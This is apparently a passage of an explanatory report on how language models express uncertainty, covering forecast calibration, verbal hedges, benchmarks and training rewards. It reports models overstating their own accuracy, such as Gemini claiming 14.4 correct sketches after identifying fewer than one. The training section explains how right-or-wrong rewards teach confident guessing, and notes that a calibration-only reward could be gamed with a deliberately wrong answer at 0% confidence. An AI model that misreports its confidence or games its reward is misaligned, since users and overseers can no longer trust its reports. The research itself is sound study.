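GPT-4o underestimated how often stocks rise sharply. The return was above the high end of its range in 19.3% of cases and below the low end in 11.4%, when each should have been about 10%. Yet its average forecast was too high, at 2.0% a month, compared with average returns of 1.38% in the data it received and 1.12% in the month that followed. The difference from the historical average was statistically significant, but the difference from the following month's returns could be chance in a sample this small. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

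Adding instructions to the prompt hardly helped. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, to choose a suitable statistical model, to avoid human biases, or to picture the full spread of outcomes before answering. Its forecasts still exceeded the historical average by 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 without these instructions. The chart format had a larger effect, with forecasts 1.76 points higher from bar charts of past returns than from line charts of past prices for the same stocks.

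In a separate test, GPT-4o predicted the direction of the whole market and relied too heavily on recent returns. Warning it about this error with a summary of the research reduced the weight it gave the latest month by about a third. A general instruction to avoid bias had much less effect.

GPT-4o's 69% is not directly comparable with the 36% that finance chiefs managed with their own 80% ranges. The finance chiefs forecast the whole market a year ahead, whereas GPT-4o forecast single stocks a month ahead with ten years of data in the prompt. Chen and colleagues cite other research in which people also did better when they could see past returns.

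### Growth that may stop

More capable models can give worse ranges for something that is growing quickly and may stop growing. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast several such series in *Is Capability a Liability?*. In one test, the models used five years of US house prices up to December 2005 to forecast the next three years. The more capable models tended to make worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between capability and forecast quality.

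The crash alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers simulated steady, straight-line growth followed by a sudden drop, the more capable models did better, as usual. When growth accelerated, they extended the trend more aggressively and raised the top of their range to match, but barely changed the bottom. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

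Suppose the subscription firm had 1,000 subscribers and had been growing by 8% a month. If that trend continued for three years, it would have about 16,000. If growth instead stops at 3,000, a model that put the top of its range at 16,000 would still do well on the question "Will the firm have more than 2,000 subscribers?", but a score for the whole range would show that the top was far too high. In one of the tests, a strategy game, more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions and worse on full ranges. Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, so they would not detect this fault.

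The researchers chose the house-price, Covid-19 and hyperinflation data because the trends broke, which makes trend-following look especially bad. Measles data not selected this way showed the same pattern less strongly, and influenza data did not show it. Telling the models what the numbers measured reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation. A firm whose sales are growing fast should probably ask the model separately what could end the growth and how large sales would be if it ended.

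### How sure models are of their own answers

Other studies ask models how likely their answers are to be correct. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on yes-or-no reasoning problems. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5) percentage points. People who answered some of the same problems expected to get 70% right and got 66%. They were about as accurate as GPT-4o but much less overconfident.

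The difference came mainly from the less confident answers. When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time. GPT-4o was about as overconfident at 100% confidence, but its accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. People were right slightly more than half the time even when they said they were guessing. An older model's answers at 80% stated confidence may therefore be right much less than 80% of the time.

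Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science questions. To study difficulty separately, the researchers had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models then gave the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true chance:

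| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but by less than their accuracy did. People usually show the same pattern, although the Canadian intelligence analysts showed the reverse. A manager should therefore discount a model's confidence most on the hardest questions.

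Asking a model for its confidence and its answers in separate prompts can improve calibration on hard questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and asked for the answers separately. On expert-level physics questions, its calibration error was 21 points, compared with 32 when they asked for both in one prompt. On high-school biology, where the error was already small, separate prompts increased it slightly.

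The psychologist Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four models to estimate their scores before and after answering trivia questions, predicting football games and Oscar winners, and identifying sketches. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

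Gemini's result is an extreme case, and the researchers collected the data over two years from models that are now old. In the football predictions, however, ChatGPT was well calibrated on average and people were slightly underconfident, though neither could tell their good predictions from their bad ones (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*).

Newer models still differ in how well they judge their past answers. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four agents forecast 104 matches and assess their picks afterwards. The agents called their wrong picks "incorrect" between 36% and 86% of the time, depending on the agent. In the eight matches that all four got wrong, every agent had backed the favourite, which may have been a sensible forecast even though the pick was wrong. A firm that wants to know how often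 its model is right should keep its own record instead of asking the model.

### Accuracy and calibration on live questions

ForecastBench compares AI systems' probabilities for future events with those of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. It converts Brier scores to a scale adjusted for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a perfect forecast scores 100% on this scale and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

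In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. There may still be a difference that the data couldn't establish. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using those predictions as a fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness.

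A more recent study, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), compared people and AI systems in the same season. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The gap between the teams had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The top ForecastBench system searches for news and combines several models, so a manager who types a question into a chatbot can't count on the same accuracy.

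These results measure accuracy, and a system can become more accurate while remaining overconfident. The evidence on calibration is less consistent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, worse than the 0.084 for the site's users. The models systematically gave events too high a probability. Events they put at about 50% usually happened less than half the time.

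What the study calls overconfidence is partly a bias towards "yes". A model that gives a 40% chance to events that happen 20% of the time should have been surer that they would not happen. For the subscription firm, this bias matters most in how the question is worded. If the firm asks "Will we lose more than 14% of subscribers?" and "Will we lose 14% or fewer?" in separate conversations, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, and both are suspect if they add up to more.

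*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts from seven model versions, but it averaged the seven sets of probabilities before checking them. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, so each model could have been overconfident even though the average was not. The models' confidence ratings were informative, since their favoured result came true 73.1% of the time in the most confident group of forecasts and 49.8% in the least confident.

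A badly worded question can also make a model look worse calibrated than it is. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models to answer "yes" or "no" to questions from the prediction market Kalshi, then to give their confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, although it often answered "no". Its reported calibration error of 39.5 points is therefore not reliable, because it was probably giving its confidence in its own answer. If so, it was 80.1% confident on average and right 65.3% of the time, which is still overconfident by about 15 points.

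### Whether overconfidence has shrunk

Models have become less overconfident on some tests, but partly just because they answer more questions correctly. In Sun and colleagues' study, o1 and GPT-3.5 stated similar levels of confidence, but o1 was much less overconfident because it got more answers right. This kind of improvement can disappear when the questions get harder.

The life-expectancy test gives better evidence that calibration itself has improved. Models that reason before answering guessed about as well as ordinary chat models, with an average chance of being right of 54.2%, compared with 52.8% for the chat models. The reasoning models were 53.5% confident, which almost exactly matched their chance of being right, while the chat models were 66.5% confident. The chat models were generally older or smaller, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

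Progress on ranges is less clear. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, but GPT-5.4's coverage was less than a percentage point higher than GPT-5.1's, and its Winkler-type score was worse. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 gained nothing from the highest reasoning setting.

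Large errors remain on very hard tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chance of solving each of a set of open mathematical conjectures. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

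The model's probabilities were still useful for choosing which problems to try. It solved 2 of the 42 problems where it put its chance of success at 50% to 59%, and 3 of the 8 where it put it at 80% to 89%. If a model gives one price rise an 80% chance of raising profit and another 60%, the subscription firm has some reason to test the first before the second. The firm shouldn't budget as if either number were right until it has compared the model's earlier forecasts with its own results.

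## How models put uncertainty into words

Most business advice expresses confidence in words rather than percentages. A consultant writes that a price rise "should pay off", and the client has to judge how sure the consultant is. Models usually write the same way, so researchers need to turn the wording into a number before they can check whether that confidence is justified.

### Scoring a sentence

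*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* began with whole sentences rather than a short list of hedges. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 40,000 sentences answering 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. The researchers sampled 10,000 of these, and five people rated each one from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded, regardless of whether it was true.

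One of the sentences was "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." The raters gave it 50, 55, 60, 45 and 65, so its linguistic confidence is the average, 55%.

The researchers then trained a small language model to predict these averages, so that nobody has to rate each new answer by hand. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when they asked GPT-5 for a rating.

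Real readers disagree more than that 7-point error suggests. The researchers discarded ratings far from those of their most reliable raters, which removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings and left 1,622 usable sentences. Some were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others probably came from people who understand "I believe" differently.

### Right, or only sincere

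Researchers can compare a sentence's score with how often such answers are right, which tests calibration. They can also compare it with the model's internal confidence, and they call a match between these two *faithfulness*. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split an answer into separate claims and calculate:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |linguistic confidence − internal confidence|

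The researchers estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting the answers that support the claim. If 6 of the 20 supported the October date, internal confidence would be 30%. The sentence's wording conveys 55% confidence, so the gap would be 25 points and faithfulness would be 0.75.

An answer can be faithful and still be overconfident. In the earlier case, the model assumes an 8% loss every time, so all 20 repeated answers agree that "profit will rise at $55". That wording sounds about 95% sure and the agreement is 100%, so faithfulness is 0.95. If such advice turns out right for only 70% of firms, the wording is 25 points too confident. Yona and colleagues call errors made with high internal confidence "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. The firm could supply that knowledge here, but only if the model mentioned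 its 8% assumption.

Wording can also be calibrated but unfaithful, meaning that it matches how often the model is right but not the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model answers each of 20 pricing questions by writing that the price rise will "probably" be profitable, which sounds 70% sure. Fourteen of the rises are profitable, so the wording is well calibrated. But when researchers ask each question repeatedly, the model gives the same advice every time on ten questions and only 40% of the time on the other ten. Measured by this consistency, its internal confidence is 100% on the first ten and 40% on the rest, so the wording is off by 30 points on every question.

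The two tests conflict in practice as well. *MetaFaith* found that some methods for bringing confidence into line with accuracy made wording less faithful.

A firm mostly cares about calibration, but faithfulness may be easier to achieve because it doesn't require a model to detect its own errors. A model that refuses doubtful questions instead of hedging can withhold many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with typical ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. It could have given those answers and marked them as doubtful.

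### What models do with and without a request to hedge

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* used its scorer to test ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to hedge if it was uncertain. The table gives results for six of the models. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

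| Model | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, asked to hedge | Separation, plain | Separation, asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 points | 20 points | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 | 19 | 51% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 34 | 76% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70 | 43 | 55% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 47 | 50% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 | 63 | 47% | 56% |

With the plain prompt, most models' wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding one sentence to the prompt improved this separation a lot for Claude Sonnet 4 and hardly at all for GPT-5, although GPT-5's wording did improve when it reasoned for longer. Part of the gain may come from refusals. The study counted a refusal as zero confidence, so a model could increase its separation by declining questions it would have got wrong.

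Asking for a percentage wasn't always better than asking for hedges. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages had a calibration error of 49 points and a separation of 49%, both much worse than its hedges. GPT-5's percentages did better than its hedges, with a separation of 72%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so a firm should test both methods on its own questions before choosing.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

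A model may use hedges in its own consistent way. If its "probably" always meant 90%, a firm could learn that and adjust. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this idea on seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven sets of questions. For each hedge, they measured how often answers containing it were right, then checked whether that figure held for new questions.

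Calibration held fairly well for questions from the same set, with an average error of 8 points. For questions from a different set, the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points from asking the models for percentages. The order of the hedges by reliability also changed between subjects, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. If "fairly certain" was more reliable than "likely" on one subject, it often wasn't on another.

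Claims with the same hedge tended to be right more often on subjects where the model was more accurate overall. "Probably" seems to mean roughly "as sure as usual for this kind of question". So if a firm finds that its model's "probably" claims about invoices are right 85% of the time, it shouldn't expect the same accuracy from "this price increase will probably raise profits".

A year later, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test with internal confidence in place of accuracy. They averaged a model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with internal confidence of 90%, 80% and 70%, its value would be 80%. They did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Here are five of the models:

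| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Spread between hedges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Each error is the average gap between a hedge's value and the model's internal confidence when it used that hedge again, so 0.26 means 26 percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' values divided by their average. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges averaged 80%, a spread of 0.08 would mean they typically differed from that average by about 6 percentage points.

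Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the table, but small errors don't necessarily make a model's hedges informative. If all of its hedges mean nearly the same thing, each one is easy to predict, and readers learn little from any of them. Across the 13 models, larger ones tended to use hedges more consistently but didn't make their meanings any more distinct.

The rank correlations were 0.68 or higher for most models, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the stability in the markers' order therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A manager can learn something from whether a model hedged at all, but much less from whether it wrote "likely"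 or "possibly".

### Whether there is confidence to express

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models have a usable sense of confidence, at least on multiple-choice questions. Poor hedges therefore don't necessarily mean that models lack one.

Researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. They calculated its confidence from its token probabilities, which they corrected using separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty was. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. The prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", so a different prompt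 would probably change that figure.

To show that confidence caused the choice, the researchers changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern of internal activity that differed between confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it.

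Each model also rated its answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only weakly with the token probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, yet both helped predict when a model would decline to answer. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered contained the information in both measures and more.

This confidence is not a reliable sign that an answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma's token-based confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 62% of the time. A choice between "raise" and "hold" resembles those questions, but an open-ended pricing plan doesn't, and there is less evidence about confidence in open-ended answers.

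### Choosing words for a known probability

The error could also come from the choice of words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) isolated that step by giving nine models the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of some event, such as a flood or a good night for seeing the aurora. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

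The score ranged from 0 to 1 and was highest when a model used the whole list and used stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its phrases also came within about 8 points of the values that experts assign to them, compared with 24 to 41 points for the smaller models in that check. All nine models tended to overstate how likely things were, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about a point.

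GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on the certainty of the forecast, and no other model reached 0.40. The models kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the estimates. Giving the models the summary figures didn't help, which suggests that they had difficulty with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

The test of certainty was probably too harsh, because even its vaguest forecasts were fairly precise. When the chance was near 50%, the estimates ranged from roughly 36% to 64%, so a sensible model had no reason to say "completely uncertain", but models lost points for leaving that phrase out. When the researchers scored certainty by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

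American intelligence analysts have to keep these two judgments separate. On this evidence, GPT-5.4 could be trusted to write "it is likely that you would lose fewer than 14% of subscribers" if it had calculated the probability. It would be less dependable in the next sentence, where it should describe how good the evidence for that estimate is.

### Better prompts, training and rewriting

In *MetaFaith*, which covered 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, telling a model to express uncertainty made its wording only slightly more faithful. Longer instructions, which told the model to reflect on how sure it was and to treat that as part of the answer, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. People preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

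When Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind, the spread between hedges fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt may bring a model's overall tone closer to its internal confidence but make individual hedges harder to tell apart.

Training can teach a model to hedge without a special prompt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* measured how much Qwen3-8B's repeated answers agreed on 200 questions, then trained it on 8,000 answers with hedges that matched the level of agreement. With a plain prompt, its separation on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, rose from 50% to 73%, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 28 points. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, calibration error fell only from 78 to 76 points, and asking the original model to hedge worked better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully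 Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also measures agreement between repeated answers, but takes its hedges from a fixed table. It adds the hedge after the claim or has another model work it into the sentence, aiming to change the wording of the claims but not their content.

A firm that can't retrain its model can rewrite the answers instead. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps, shown here for the subscription firm with invented numbers:

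1. **Estimate confidence.** Ask the model 20 times. If 18 answers recommend $55, confidence is 90%.
2. **Correct it with past results.** Fit a curve to earlier answers that turned out right or wrong. The curve multiplies the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by one number and adds another. If the fitted numbers are 0.4 and 0, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.88, and 90% becomes 71%.
3. **Look up hedges.** Search a list of phrases that readers have scored and take the five closest to 71%. The search also considers how much readers disagree about each phrase.
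4. **Rewrite.** Have another model put a suitable hedge into the answer without changing its meaning, as in "Raising the price to $55 would probably increase profit."

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b. It reduced calibration error by up to 58% and worked better than simply asking the models to hedge. It also helped when the past results came from a different set of questions, reducing calibration error by 30% to 62% on average when confidence was taken from repeated answers. They also report gains in "faithfulness", by which they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, not whether the words match the model's internal confidence.

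The readers in this experiment were three small language models. Their scores correlated well with human ratings (about 0.85), but the same three models scored both the list of hedges and the rewritten answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the answers to how those models score, and a test with human readers could show a smaller gain.

Rewriting also leaves unstated assumptions unstated. The corrected answer has "probably" in place of "will" but still omits the 8% assumption. Like conformal prediction, the method needs a record of earlier cases and their outcomes.

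### From trivia to recommendations

Nearly all of these results come from short answers to questions with one right answer. A recommendation contains many claims, and averaging over them can hide a problem with the most important one. For example, a reply to the subscription firm might make five claims. Four are simple arithmetic, which the model states firmly and works out the same way every time. The fifth, that profit will rise, sounds 95% sure, but only 55% of repeated answers support it. By the *MetaFaith* formula, the reply scores 1 − 0.40/5 = 0.92, even though it badly overstates the model's confidence in the claim the decision depends on.

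Scoring the tone of longer texts is feasible. *MetaFaith* compared its automatic scorer with existing human ratings of 800 texts of various lengths and found a correlation of 0.68. That is good enough to compare models over many answers, but not to judge a single report.

Readers also differ over what hedges mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* concedes that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as either 30% or 70% confidence. In the earlier example of a price rise that either gains the firm $2,200 or loses it $2,000, raising the price is worthwhile if the chance of the gain is above about 48%. A manager who took "I believe profit would rise" to mean 70% could therefore raise the price, while one who took it to mean 30% could leave it unchanged.

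Cerda-Mardini and colleagues come closest to testing advice, but they did not examine whether models suggest suitable actions or explain trade-offs. They mention an approach by Band and colleagues that would suit recommendations better, because it judges a long answer by whether people can make well-calibrated predictions after reading it. The subscription firm could try a small version by having several managers separately read the model's reply and write down the chance that profit will rise. If their figures ranged from 40% to 90%, even carefully hedged wording would have failed to convey how likely a rise was.

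## How training rewards confident answers, and how the reward can be changed

Models often have more information about their own reliability than their wording conveys, partly because of how they are trained. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *post-training*, developers then adjust how it behaves, often through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If answers without qualifications get higher rewards than qualified ones, the model gradually learns to leave qualifications out.

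### What raters and reward models prefer

One kind of reward comes from people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the model that customers will talk to.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of overconfidence in the training process, using models from 2023 and earlier. Two versions of GPT-3, one only pretrained and the other also trained on written instructions, used more hedges than expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". The version trained on preferences used more expressions of certainty than hedges. The Llama 2 models changed in a broadly similar way, although that comparison can't separate the effect of preferences from that of instructions.

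The researchers then used an open reward model to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Openings that didn't mention confidence scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. The flat reply to the subscription firm doesn't mention confidence either.

The raters' own choices showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, raters marked down doubt, with hedges appearing in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. But they didn't favour added certainty, as expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

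Tone may not fully explain the raters' choices. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the answers that expressed certainty. Raters who simply preferred correct answers would therefore have rejected more of the hedged ones. The test with bare openings avoids this problem, but it covers only one reward model.

Even a slight preference for confident wording can have a large effect once developers train on it. Suppose a reward model gives "profit will rise" a score of 1.0 and "profit will probably rise" a score of 0.9. Because the unhedged version scores higher every time, enough training could remove the hedge from nearly every answer.

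A 2024 study by Leng and colleagues provides some later evidence for this bias. It found that standard reward models give high scores to answers that state high confidence, according to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). Leng and colleagues also proposed two ways to correct the reward model, but neither improved calibration much when *Rewarding Doubt* compared them on trivia questions. The corrected models had calibration errors of 33 and 36 points, against 35 for a model without any such training.

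Other results point the other way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the confidence percentages given by models trained on preferences are better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. In *MetaFaith*, people mostly preferred answers whose hedges tracked the model's internal confidence, so they may dislike empty hedges more than doubt itself.

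### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Many training tasks have a right answer, so developers can score them without human raters. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

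Suppose two models have the same knowledge and face the same 100 questions. Each has a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 30% chance on the other 40. A cautious model answers the 60, gets 57 right and responds "I don't know" to the rest. A guessing model answers all 100 and gets 69 right. The guessing model scores higher if only correct answers count, although it gives 31 wrong answers and the cautious model gives 3.

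Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification. A model that asks the subscription firm how many customers it lost last time would score the same as one that replies with nonsense.

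Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and they often use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training. According to Damani and colleagues, almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has used such a reward.

Some errors arise earlier, in pretraining. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date. Kalai and colleagues infer that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could still teach it to say that it doesn't know. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

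### A penalty for wrong answers

To avoid rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold, *t*, stated in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The penalty follows from the break-even point. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then:

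expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. To make it exactly zero at *p* = *t*, the grader sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
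|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. At that threshold, the cautious model in the example above scores 57 − 3 × 3 = 48, and the guessing model scores 69 − 3 × 31 = −24, so the ranking reverses.

Many exams for people have used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt them, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little effect while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold. Without it, a model has no information about whether the grader prefers more answers or fewer errors. With it, the same model can answer less often at a 90% threshold than at 50%, and testers can check whether its accuracy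 and error rate change accordingly.

In business, the threshold should depend on what is at stake. In the earlier example, a price rise either gains the firm $2,200 or costs it $2,000, so it pays if the chance of the gain is above about 48%. If *t* is set there, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2,000/2,200, the possible loss divided by the possible gain. A general benchmark can't be matched to every user's stakes, so Kalai and colleagues accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds. But a model trained on a fixed 75% threshold would learn to answer "I don't know" at 60% confidence, even though 60% is enough for this firm to raise the price.

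### Rewarding accurate percentages

Instead of choosing between an answer and a refusal, a model can give its answer with a percentage, and the developer can reward it for both. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual right-or-wrong score:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the stated confidence is 95%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. If it is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. In general, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true chance that the answer is right, so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

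The right-or-wrong part of the reward is still necessary. A model rewarded only for calibration could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, that answer earns 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. A model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

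The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Version | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
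|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The middle row is direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error of 37 points, the figure in the table. The same calculation gives 46 points for the other sets. This version's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it seems to have claimed near certainty about almost everything. Its calibration on similar questions improved only because it got more of them right.

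Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly removed the error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting the version with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence was far less effective, reducing its error on those questions only from 37 to 34 points.

The method worked less well on question sets it was not trained on, where the error was still large at 21 points. The model also sometimes gave conflicting answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward cut calibration error from 26 to 10 points with almost the same accuracy. First showing the model examples of good uncertainty analysis reduced the error to 8 points, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without them.

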